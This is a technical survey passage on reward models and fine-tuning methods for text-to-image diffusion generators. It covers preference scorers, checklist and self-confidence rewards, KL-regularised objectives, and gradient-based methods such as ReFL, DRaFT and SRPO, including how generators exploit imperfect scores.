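HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and adds a few layers that produce the score. These layers output the mean and spread of a bell curve of possible scores, rather than a single number, and the model predicts preference by averaging over both images' curves. If the two scores are certain and differ by 2, the model predicts that 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring image. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5, the prediction drops to about 77%, so a mistaken label causes a smaller loss.

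Most of HPSv3's improvement came from the larger network. With the same training, CLIP reached 63.5% on HPDv3, while a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% and the 7-billion version reached 76.9%. Replacing the bell curve with an ordinary score lowered the 7-billion version's result only to 76.3%.

A vision-language model can also supply a score without added layers. Su and colleagues asked one whether a picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. Other systems have the model write out a judgment. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) groups UnifiedReward and RewardDance, both from 2025, as generative reward models, whose reward comes from the language model's own output. UnifiedReward is a single model for judging images, videos and answers to questions about pictures.

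Preference training seems to damage the abilities that make these models attractive. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they took to be its starting point:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageReward test) | 56.6% | 66.8% |
| Same words, different arrangement (Winoground) | 83.4% | 66.9% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 97.0% | 85.9% |
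| Counting (CV-Count) | 70.5% | 62.7% |

Part of the gap could come from a difference between model versions, since Ma, Shui and colleagues say they started from the older Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model themselves, and the usual remedies did little. Training a LoRA adapter or only the last four layers preserved slightly more visual skill but lowered preference accuracy somewhat, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones did not help. Training the "Yes" probability kept most of the skill but made predictions of human choices about 2 points less accurate.

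They blame the data. In an ordinary pair, the better image often differs from the worse one in style and sharpness as well as in how well it matches the prompt, so a model can predict most choices without checking the prompt closely. Their solution, CrossPairs, adds pairs with one image and two captions, one true and one false. To see why this works, split the score into a part a(x) that depends only on the image and a remainder m(x, c) that depends on the match with the caption. The loss uses only the difference

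[a(x) + m(x, true caption)] − [a(x) + m(x, false caption)] = m(x, true caption) − m(x, false caption)

so the appearance of the image cancels out. They mixed about 37,000 such pairs, converted from existing question-answering data, with about 120,000 from ImageReward. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model reached 66.3% on the ImageReward test, close to HPSv3, and was much better than the other preference-trained models at the visual tests. As a reward for training, it raised GenEval scores by 5.5% on average over the alternatives.

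Su and colleagues trained a generator against HPSv3, and it produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white one. Ban and colleagues found the same drift towards photographs with a different reward model and generator. A preference for photographs looks like a common bias in human votes, or at least in what reward models learn from them.

### Scorers that reason before judging

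Some newer reward models write an analysis before giving a verdict. RubricRM takes a prompt and two images and first writes criteria for that prompt, each with a weight and a description of what each score means. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion and adds up the weighted scores. Suppose prompt match has weight 0.6 and realism has weight 0.4. An image that scores 4 on prompt match and 2 on realism gets 3.2, while one that scores 2 and 4 gets 2.8, so the first wins.

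Kan and colleagues trained the reward model in two stages. First, they told Gemini 3.1 Pro which image people preferred in each of about 17,000 pairs and had it write analyses, which the reward model learned to imitate. They then used GRPO to reward the model for giving scores close to Gemini's on another 15,000 pairs. Imitation raised the 9-billion-parameter version from 66.9% to 70.3% on MMRB2, and GRPO added another 1.7 points.

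| Judge | How it judges | MMRB2, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP score | 54.0% | – |
| HPSv2 | CLIP score | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| PickScore | CLIP score | 57.6% | 70.0% |
| UnifiedReward-9B | vision-language judge | 57.9% | 69.2% |
| HPSv3 | vision-language model with score layers | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think-9B | reasons with fixed criteria | 65.5% | 72.8% |
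| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | reasons with adaptable criteria | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | writes and applies weighted criteria | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general model, reasons first | 74.4% | 73.9% |

The ImageReward figure comes from Hu and colleagues, and the others come from Kan and colleagues. The two UnifiedReward-9B models use the same base network, so the 7.6-point difference between them on MMRB2 is fairly good evidence that reasoning helps on difficult pairs, although their training also differs in other ways. On GenAI-Bench, the scores span only about 5 points, from HPSv2 to RubricRM.

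These models have drawbacks as training rewards. They provide no easy gradient and write many words per judgment. RubricRM's marks also apply only to the two images being compared, so ranking a large group requires many comparisons. Kan and colleagues warn that the written criteria may reproduce Gemini's biases and may not explain the decision. High accuracy on these benchmarks also doesn't show how the score behaves once a generator starts to exploit it.

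### Checklists made from the prompt

Another way to check more closely whether an image matches its prompt is to turn the prompt into questions. For each of 10,000 training prompts, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a list of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, about the requested objects, colours, positions, styles and text. The questions form a tree, so if the answer to "is there a dog?" is no, then "is the dog brown?" counts as no without being asked. During training, an open vision-language model with 27 billion parameters answers the questions, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

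A checklist only covers what the prompt mentions, so it needs to be combined with a preference score that covers everything else. Even together, they encourage clutter, because an extra object can make a requested one easier to recognise. For a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the trained generator added a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore wrote further questions about unwanted additions. They used these only for prompts that another model had classified as strict, because looser prompts, such as one for a country road in an Impressionist style, leave room for additions like a few flowers.

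The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained FLUX.2-dev won against the untrained one, according to two AI judges.

| Reward | Arena score, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena score, judged by GPT-5.4 | PickScore, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Preference score and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
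| The same, with questions about additions on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |

The checklist alone won about 37% with either judge. Asking about additions on every prompt, strict or not, lowered the best result from 64.2% to 60.5%.

Ban and colleagues also repeated the full recipe with different numbers of votes behind the Arena score. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with about 5.6 million. Adding the checklist and the questions about additions raised the win rate more than increasing the votes from 10,000 to 5.6 million.

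These win rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, and each run used one random seed. The judges also disagree about which preference score is better in the full recipe, where Gemini favoured the Arena score and GPT-5.4 favoured PickScore. Human votes on the leaderboard do confirm a gain. The full recipe raised FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,190 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 58% of comparisons with the original. Some of that gain may come from matching the tastes of Arena's voters, since the reward model learned from votes on the same site.

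### Rewards without human labels

All these scores depend on human choices or on another model's ability to interpret pictures. Two recent methods use only the generator. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) proposes SOLACE, which measures how well the generator can denoise its own finished image. SOLACE adds known noise ε to the finished latent x₀, uses the network to predict the velocity v, and estimates the noise as v + x₀. A smaller squared error in that estimate gives a higher reward. Kim and Cho expected a generator trained on many real images to denoise pictures more accurately when they are realistic and match the prompt.

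Kim and Cho reported that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way raised its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text-rendering score from 0.61 to 0.67. Forty participants generally preferred the trained model's images. But a model can easily exploit this reward by producing blank pictures, which are very simple to denoise. Training on too many of the denoising steps produced textureless images, so they trained only on the last 60% of the steps, which avoided the problem.

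Lee and colleagues tested the public SOLACE model and found that it scored 0.69 on GenEval and 0.63 on text rendering, the same as the model without SOLACE training under their protocol. Within groups of 16 images for the same prompt, the SOLACE reward had a correlation of −0.75 with compressed file size, a rough measure of visual complexity. It ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 48% of the time on GenEval prompts and 51% on text prompts. When they trained a model on this reward with their own settings, its GenEval score fell to 0.47.

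Their alternative, CANDOR, measures how much the prompt helps:

D = log(error without the prompt) − log(error with the prompt)

Suppose a detailed image has an error of 0.80 without the prompt and 0.72 with it, while a plainer one has 0.40 and 0.36. The prompt removes a tenth of the error in both cases, so both get D = 0.105. A blank image with an error of 0.10 either way gets D = 0, although SOLACE would rank it highest. D was almost unrelated to complexity and ranked correct images above incorrect ones 60% of the time on GenEval and 63% on text.

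With CANDOR as the only reward, the text-rendering score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 and the average ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.09. GenEval rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, and stronger classifier-free guidance achieved nearly as much without training. CANDOR also raised the PickScore of a model that other researchers had already trained on PickScore, from 23.47 to 23.55. These results come from one base model and one random seed, and no people rated the images. Scoring an image also took more compute than generating it. Lee and colleagues used 8 noise samples at 5 noise levels, each with and without the prompt, so scoring took 80 network runs per image, compared with about 20 for generation.

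Neither reward uses human choices between images. CANDOR makes the generator more likely to produce pictures that the prompt explains well, according to what the generator learned from captioned images. People often like such pictures, which would account for the higher preference scores, but a dull picture that follows the prompt exactly can also earn a high reward. Kim and Cho acknowledge that their signal aligns only weakly with human preference, and Lee and colleagues say that a specific preference still needs its own reward. CANDOR is therefore better suited to supplementing a preference score than to replacing it.

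### Testing a reward model before training

A developer can find many of these problems with a few days of work on the untrained generator.

1. **Measure agreement on the right images.** Take 400 prompts like those that users will send, make two images for each with the generator, and have three people choose between them. Compare how often two people agree with how often the scorer matches one person. With 400 pairs, the scorer's accuracy is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, so a 2-point lead over another scorer means little.

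2. **Compare the spread with the noise.** Score 24 images for each of 50 prompts, then change the brightness by an amount that nobody would notice and score them again. If this moves the scores about as much as changing the seed does, much of the training signal will be noise. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on images with small random changes in colour to make it less sensitive to them.

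3. **Reverse one detail.** Write a prompt and a copy with one relation changed, such as left to right, make an image from each, and check both by eye. The scorer should prefer the image that fits the original prompt. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) used 365 pairs of this kind and had the vision-language judges compare each pair in both orders. Su and colleagues' test with two captions is an alternative that needs only one image.

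4. **Try the likely exploits.** Take good images and increase the saturation, add meaningless lettering, clear the background, or replace a requested drawing with a photograph. The score should not rise.

5. **Filter harder.** For 200 prompts, generate 256 images each, and have people compare the highest-scoring image of the first 16 with the highest-scoring of all 256. This takes 51,200 images, less than a third of the number in one of Ban and colleagues' runs. If people do not prefer the winner from the larger pool, the score already overrates something that the untrained generator can make, and training would probably make it common.

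## Writing the training objective and why it is hard to optimise

Once a reward model has passed these tests, the developer has to decide how far the generator may move from its starting point in exchange for a higher score. The usual objective makes this trade explicit. For a prompt c, let p be the distribution of images from the generator in training and p_ref that of the reference model. Training looks for the p that maximises

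average of r(x, c) over images x from p − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

where r is the reward model's score and the KL divergence is the average of log( p / p_ref ) over the same images. The positive number β sets the price, so one unit of divergence costs β points of score. Su and colleagues use this objective for image generators, as do Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*.

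### The distribution that solves it

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation for a generator with a countable set of outputs. A Lagrange multiplier μ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of one image to zero gives

r(x) − β · [ log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) + 1 ] + μ = 0

Solving for p(x), and collecting everything that is the same for all images into one constant Z, gives

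p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p_ref(x) · exp( r(x) / β ) over all images. The objective is strictly concave, so only this distribution, usually called the tilted distribution, maximises it.

A generator might make only two images for some prompt, a poor one with a score of 0 90% of the time and a good one with a score of 1 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, the good image's weight is 0.1 · e² = 0.74 and the poor one's stays at 0.9, so the good image's share rises to 0.74 / 1.64, or 45%. With β = 0.1, the good image's weight is 0.1 · e¹⁰ = 2,203 and its share is 99.96%.

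At β = 0.5, a model that always produced the good image would do worse than the untrained model. Its average score would be 1, but its divergence would be log 10, or 2.30, so the penalty would be 1.15 and the objective −0.15. The objective is 0.10 for the untrained model and 0.25 for the 45% mixture.

As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring image, even if another scores almost as high. At β = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 1 at β = 0.1. An objective with no penalty therefore leads to one image per prompt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states this as a proposition for language models with pass-or-fail rewards. That is slightly too strong, because any mixture of passing answers earns the same reward, but learned scores for images rarely tie. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable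 Rewards*, saw this collapse when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score on 45 animal prompts. The images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring ones.

A KL penalty ensures that every output that was possible before training stays possible, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this rules out collapse. However, an output can stay possible and still become very rare. In the example with β = 0.1, the poor image appears only about once in 2,450 tries. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better explanation: maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes it, so β needs careful tuning.

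The formula also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, which real networks can't. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the effect of this limitation using tiny language models that predict each token from the previous one alone. With β = 0.02, training made 99.6% of outputs valid but left very little variety among them. The resulting distribution was at a distance of 0.70 from the intended target, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, while another model of the same kind was only 0.36 away. Image generators are much more flexible, so the size of this effect may not carry over.

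### Why the scale of the score matters

The solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r / β, so multiplying every score by five at β = 0.5 has the same effect as lowering β to 0.1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of a score trained on comparisons therefore doesn't matter here.

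Comparisons give the scores a natural unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.0 means people prefer the higher-scoring image by odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the generator's original odds of making that image rather than the other by the same factor. But developers often rescale scores afterwards, and different reward models use very different units. When Clark and colleagues combined three scores, they used weights of 10 for PickScore, 2 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for the aesthetic score because the gradients differed greatly in size.

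The training algorithm can also rescale scores. According to Lee and colleagues, Flow-GRPO's code divides each centred score by the standard deviation over the whole batch. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the scores become five times larger relative to the penalty, so the same β restrains the generator less. Choi and colleagues subtract the group average but do not divide, partly because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard.

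### Three routes and what stands in their way

Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution by computing the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible image. Developers instead change the generator's weights, in three main ways. They can send the reward gradient back through the sampler, treating sampling as one long differentiable calculation. They can use a policy gradient, treating each denoising step as a decision and making the decisions that led to high scores more likely. Or they can use the reward model to rank finished images and retrain the generator on the better ones.

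| Obstacle | Routes that avoid it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No cheap likelihood for a finished image | Reward gradient, sorted images | A differentiable score for the first, a less direct signal for the second |
| Long chains of gradients | Policy gradient, sorted images | Many more images to generate and score |
| Unreliable scores for noisy images | Sorted images, full reward gradient | A complete image for every score |
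| One score for all steps | Reward gradient | Memory and unstable gradients |
| A score that only approximates preference | None | – |

### Likelihoods and the penalty

The ordinary sampler adds no randomness after the seed, so the probability density of a finished image depends on which seed leads to it and on how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that seed. Computing this density for a latent of 262,144 numbers takes far more computation than making the image.

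Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by changing the sampler. Zhang and Liu describe how the Flow-GRPO sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step and corrects the velocity so that the latents at each time have the same distribution as before. Each step then follows a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s and a mean m that depends on the network. The log-probability of landing on x is −‖x − m‖² / (2s²) plus a constant, and the sum over all steps gives the log-probability of the path. The developer must store the path and use the noisy sampler, since without noise the Gaussian shrinks to a point.

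Choi and colleagues estimate the likelihood from the finished image alone. They add noise to it, measure the squared error in the network's velocity prediction, and treat a smaller error as a higher likelihood. The estimate is an approximation because it rests on a lower bound, but it works with any sampler and lets them discard the sampling path. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the choice between this estimate and one based on the path affected speed and final performance more than the choice of policy-gradient loss did.

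The KL penalty has the same problem, because it compares the probabilities of finished images. In practice, developers compare the denoising paths that the two models take from the same seed. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this changes the solution. Each seed gets its own tilted distribution, but every seed remains as likely as before, so the generator can't make up for a poor seed by using a better one more often.

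In the two-image example, suppose that half of the seeds lead to the good image 20% of the time and the other half never do, so the overall rate is still 10%. With β = 0.5, the best solution raises the rate to 65% for the first half and leaves it at zero for the second, which gives 32% overall instead of 45%. If the sampler adds no noise, each seed has only one possible image, and the penalty prevents training from changing anything.

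Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' remedy is to add so much noise during training that the finished image no longer depends on the seed. Every seed then leads to the good image 10% of the time, and the solution is 45% again. With pure noise at t = 1, the required noise level is

σ(t) = √( 2t / (1 − t) )

This grows without limit as t approaches 1. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that implementations must cut it off there and take smaller steps. The released Flow-GRPO models used 0.7 · √( t / (1 − t) ), which has about a quarter of the variance. If Domingo-Enrich and colleagues are right, those models were trained towards something other than the tilted distribution, although nobody seems to have measured how much this affects the images.

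### Long chains, noisy images and late scores

Sending a gradient back through the sampler requires the intermediate results of every network pass, so 50 denoising steps take roughly 50 times the memory of one. Clark and colleagues reduced this by storing only the latent at the start of each step and recomputing the other results during the backward pass. This means running every network pass again, but the stored latents take negligible memory. At 262,144 numbers per latent and two bytes per number, the latents for 50 steps take about 26 megabytes.

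Even with recomputing, the gradient can grow too large, because the chain rule multiplies the effects of successive steps. If each step enlarges a small change by 10%, 50 steps enlarge it 117 times. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew with the number of steps they backpropagated through, and that results got worse beyond 10 steps. Limiting the size of the gradient helped only partly. Backpropagating through just the last few steps worked better, though it ignored how earlier steps affected the score.

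Policy gradients avoid backpropagating through the long chain of denoising steps, because they treat each step separately and need only the final score. But a score carries much less information than a gradient, which also indicates how each pixel should change. Clark and colleagues reported that their gradient-based method raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an early policy-gradient method. Retraining on sorted images also avoids the long chain, since the ordinary denoising loss involves one step at a time.

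Scores for half-finished images would help, but reward models are trained on finished ones. Xu and colleagues point out that annotators can't sensibly compare pictures that are still full of noise, so collecting preferences on them directly is unlikely to work. The usual workaround is to score the clean image that the generator predicts at a given step, xₜ − t · v. This prediction is blurry in the early steps, which is why ImageReward's scores separated good seeds from bad ones only late in the denoising.

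In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) got better predictions by taking five further denoising steps instead of predicting the final image in a single step. They also found that the noisy sampler Flow-GRPO uses to work around the missing likelihood leaves some noise in the finished images, which makes their scores less reliable. Developers who sort images for retraining can avoid this by using the ordinary sampler.

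With only a final score, a policy gradient has to share it among steps that do different jobs. The early steps settle the layout and the late ones the detail. Savani and colleagues explain this by comparing the strength of the image and the noise for patterns of different fineness k:

signal-to-noise ratio = ( (1 − t) / t )² / kᵅ

The exponent α is positive because natural images have less energy in fine patterns than in coarse ones, while the noise has the same energy at every scale. If α is 2, a coarse pattern with k = 1 is as strong as the noise at t = 0.5. A pattern ten times finer matches the noise only when t falls to 0.09.

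The released Flow-GRPO models used 10 denoising steps per training image, so each group had 24 scores for 240 steps. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later one corrects it, a high final score makes both steps more likely. Savani and colleagues call this rewarding mistakes, and *DenseGRPO* (2026) and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describe similar problems. Much of the problem should average out over enough images, because a harmful step will lead to low scores more often than a good one, so the main effect is slower learning. A full reward gradient avoids this problem because it uses the chain rule to calculate how each step affected the score.

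Sorting images also removes the need to divide the score among the steps that produced an image, because retraining uses only the finished image. Xu and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, objected that such methods are indirect and may improve the generator only mildly. If developers generate the images only once, training never corrects the new mistakes that the generator makes as it changes. Generating a new set after each round fixes this but requires more computation.

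### When the score is wrong

None of the three routes can fix errors in the score, because overrating an image by one point raises its exponential weight as much as a real improvement of one point. If the image that scores 1 in the two-image example were a garish one that the reward model overrates, a training run that solved the objective perfectly at β = 0.1 would produce it 99.96% of the time.

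The reward gradient is probably the most direct way to find such errors, since researchers use the same kind of gradient to construct adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. Clark and colleagues deliberately exploited a classifier's errors this way, training a generator to make pictures of mice, bears and dogs that the classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Policy gradients and sorting can find an error only when the generator happens to make an image that benefits from it, but both methods then reinforce it. A larger β limits both the damage and genuine improvement; practical settings are covered in the later discussion of reward exploitation.

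### Moving images instead of reweighting them

KL divergence is only one way to measure how far a generator has moved. Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, propose Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps, which use a penalty based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Their penalty measures how hard one would have to steer the original generator to get from a given seed to a different image. At each moment, the cost is half the squared difference between the new velocity and the original one:

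cost( seed, image ) = smallest possible value of ½ ∫ ‖ new velocity − original velocity ‖² dt

The original image costs nothing, because reaching it takes no steering. Mammadov and colleagues proved that the whole problem then splits into a separate choice for each seed, which should lead to the image y with the highest value of

r(y) − β · cost( seed, y )

Suppose that a seed normally leads to an image with a score of 0.2. A similar image has a score of 0.8 and a transport cost of 0.4, while a very different one has a score of 1.0 and a transport cost of 2.0. The value of each image is its score minus β times its transport cost. With β = 1, the three values are 0.2, 0.4 and −1.0, so the seed should lead to the similar image. With β = 0.1, they are 0.2, 0.76 and 0.80, so it should lead to the very different one. Unlike a KL penalty on paths, the transport penalty works for a sampler without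 noise, since each seed can move to a new image at a finite transport cost. However, as the noise in the sampler shrinks to zero, the path penalty, suitably rescaled, approaches the transport cost.

Mammadov and colleagues computed both solutions exactly for a one-dimensional generator whose outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The reward was a smooth bump with a maximum of 1, and β was 1/7. With the bump centred two standard deviations from the generator's average output, the expected reward was 0.66 before training, 0.88 with the KL penalty and 0.95 with the transport penalty. At five standard deviations, the figures were 0.12, 0.30 and 0.55. Transport works better when good outputs are rare because it can move ordinary outputs towards them, while the KL solution can only multiply the small probability they already have.

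This comparison is not decisive. The two penalties measure different quantities, so the same β does not allow the same amount of change, and a smaller β would also bring the KL solution closer to the bump. The reward in the experiment was also correct everywhere, whereas a learned reward model is likely to be least reliable on images that the generator almost never makes. The KL penalty discourages training from making those images common.

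The penalties also differ in how they treat images with equal scores. If a generator draws red cars 90% of the time and blue ones 10%, and both score the same, the KL solution keeps that ratio at any β, while the transport solution can change it. Mammadov and colleagues rightly present this as extra freedom, but a developer who wants to preserve the existing variety may prefer the KL guarantee.

The choice of penalty can also determine which rewards are practical to optimise. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi study methods that steer a generator without retraining it. They find that concave rewards, which curve downwards, become tractable under a transport penalty. Under a KL penalty, the tractable rewards include convex ones, which curve upwards, if they depend on only a few dimensions. A neural network trained on human preferences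 is generally neither concave nor convex. They leave the corresponding question for fine-tuning open.

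## Sending the reward's gradient back through the image generator

Methods that send the reward gradient back into the generator's weights differ in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through and in how they keep the generator near its starting point.

### ReFL and the late denoising steps

Xu and colleagues based ReFL (reward feedback learning) on how ImageReward scores change during denoising. They generated images for one landscape prompt from several seeds, using 40 denoising steps. At each step, the generator predicted the finished image and ImageReward scored the prediction. Up to step 15, every seed scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, the better seeds began to stand out, though the final ranking was still unclear. After step 30, good and bad images were generally easy to tell apart by score.

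If the score of a blurry early prediction is a poor guide to the final picture, the gradient of that score is probably no better. The published curves come from a single prompt, so 30 out of 40 steps is a rule of thumb and may not hold for other samplers.

ReFL therefore trains only on the last ten steps. One round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of captioned images, compute the ordinary denoising loss and update the weights.
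2. Draw a prompt and a seed, pick a random stopping point between steps 30 and 40, and denoise up to it without storing anything for the gradient.
3. Run the network once more, this time storing its intermediate results, and predict the finished image from its output.
4. Score that image, and send the gradient back through the reward model, the decoder and this single network pass to the weights.

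Because the gradient goes back through only one pass of the generator, the memory needed does not grow with the number of sampling steps. The first step, which trains the generator on captioned images with the ordinary loss, protects against drift. To prevent rapid overfitting, Xu and colleagues filled half of each batch of 128 with captioned web images, drawn from a set of 625,000 selected for their looks, and multiplied the reward loss by 0.001. The ordinary loss restrains the generator less tightly than a KL penalty would, because it pulls the generator towards the captioned images whether or not the reference model would have made anything like them.

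### The 2023 comparison

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with three other ways of training Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ImageReward's scores. Dataset filtering retrains the generator with poor images labelled as such, RAFT retrains it on its own best-scoring images, and reward weighting scales each image's training loss by its score. People ranked the models' images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones. The table gives each model's win rate against the original model.

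| Method | Real users' prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |

Judging by the published win counts, each pair of models had about 370 decided comparisons on the real prompts, so each win rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction. ReFL clearly improved on the untrained model, and RAFT's decline is far too large to be chance. ReFL's lead over dataset filtering is much less certain, since it won only 52% of their direct comparisons.

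Xu and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves. RAFT and reward weighting had both beaten the untrained model in their inventors' tests, and Xu and colleagues suggest that real users' prompts revealed weaknesses that simpler prompts had not. That may be right, but using the same learning rate, batch size and number of training samples for every method, though it looks fair, could also have suited ReFL best. The judges may not have been independent, because the human evaluation followed the procedure of an earlier test in which the researchers had ranked the images themselves. The experiment is good evidence that one late step is enough to improve a generator, but weaker evidence that the reward gradient is the best method.

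### Sending the gradient through more steps

ReFL scores a prediction of the finished image. Two methods from late 2023, DRaFT (Clark and colleagues) and AlignProp, score the finished image itself and send the gradient back through the sampler that made it. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) applied AlignProp to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

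Memory was the first problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that ordinary training of this model takes about 20 gigabytes with one image at a time, so a gradient through 50 steps would need about a terabyte. They halved that by training a LoRA adapter with 800,000 weights instead of the model's 800 million. Checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results as described earlier, then reduced memory use from about 500 gigabytes to 15. It roughly doubled the computation per update, but the whole run now fitted on a single GPU.

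With memory solved, Clark and colleagues could test how far back the gradient should go. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 against HPSv2 for 10,000 updates and measured the same score on new prompts:

| Training method | Steps the gradient crosses | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT | 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT | 1 | 0.347 |
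| DRaFT-LV | 1, with extra noise samples | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 1, at a random late step | 0.343 |

Backpropagating through more steps made the result worse, even though a longer gradient captures more of how the weights affect the image. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient through more than 30 steps was almost at right angles to the one-step gradient, so the extra steps greatly change its direction. They may carry some real information about layout, but the exploding gradients described earlier seem to obscure it.

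DRaFT-LV gets more training signal from the last denoising step. It takes the finished image, adds a small amount of fresh noise, has the network remove it, and scores the result. Repeating this twice and adding up the gradients made training about twice as fast. This took about 10% more computation, because the slowest part, generating the image, happens only once.

The one-step results contradict the finding of Xu and colleagues that training on the last step alone is very unstable. Clark and colleagues trained adapters with clipped gradients, while Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model's own weights. This difference may explain the disagreement.

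A second conflict, over how many steps the gradient should pass through, is harder to settle. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that a gradient through all 50 steps collapsed the model within two epochs, after which it drew the same image for every prompt. They fixed this by picking a new random number of steps between 0 and 50 for each update. After 100 epochs, this method reached an HPSv2 reward of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed 10 steps and 2.91 for one step. Clark and colleagues found the reverse order. The AlignProp scores appear to be on a scale ten times as large as Clark and colleagues' scores. If so, Clark and colleagues' one-step model, at 0.347, scored higher than the best AlignProp model, at 0.330. AlignProp's one-step run had probably not finished learning, although the two teams also used different base models and settings.

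The model uses the same weights at every sampling step, so training only the last step also changes what the earlier steps do and can alter the whole picture. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching the adapter on for only part of the sampling. Using it for the last two steps changed little, and substantial changes required at least 10 to 20 steps. In a similar test, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the adapter mainly affected the content of the picture in early steps and fine detail in late ones.

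The training also carried over to new prompts. A model trained on 45 animal names applied the same style to other subjects. A larger DRaFT run, trained on a mixture of preference scores, almost always produced a correct picture for "a raccoon washing dishes", while the model before fine-tuning did so less than half the time. But the fine-tuned model also drew richly detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

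### Reaching the early steps with SRPO

The layout of a picture forms early, where one-step predictions are blurry and long gradients are unstable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, avoid both problems by working from a finished image. Their technique, Direct-Align, generates a clean latent x₀ without gradients and mixes in known noise ε to get xₜ. Since the noise is known, subtracting it would give back x₀ exactly, but then the network would contribute nothing and there would be no gradient. So the network removes a small part Δ of the noise, using its own estimate ε̂, and the known noise accounts for the rest:

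recovered latent = [ xₜ − Δ · ε̂ − (t − Δ) · ε ] / (1 − t) = x₀ + Δ · (ε − ε̂) / (1 − t)

The ordinary one-step prediction is the case Δ = t. At t = 0.95, where the latent is almost pure noise, it multiplies the network's error by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. With Δ = 0.025 the factor is 0.5, so the recovered picture stays close to the clean one and the reward model can evaluate it. The gradient is still approximate, because it measures how the network's estimate affects this recovered picture but ignores how the remaining denoising steps would transform the change.

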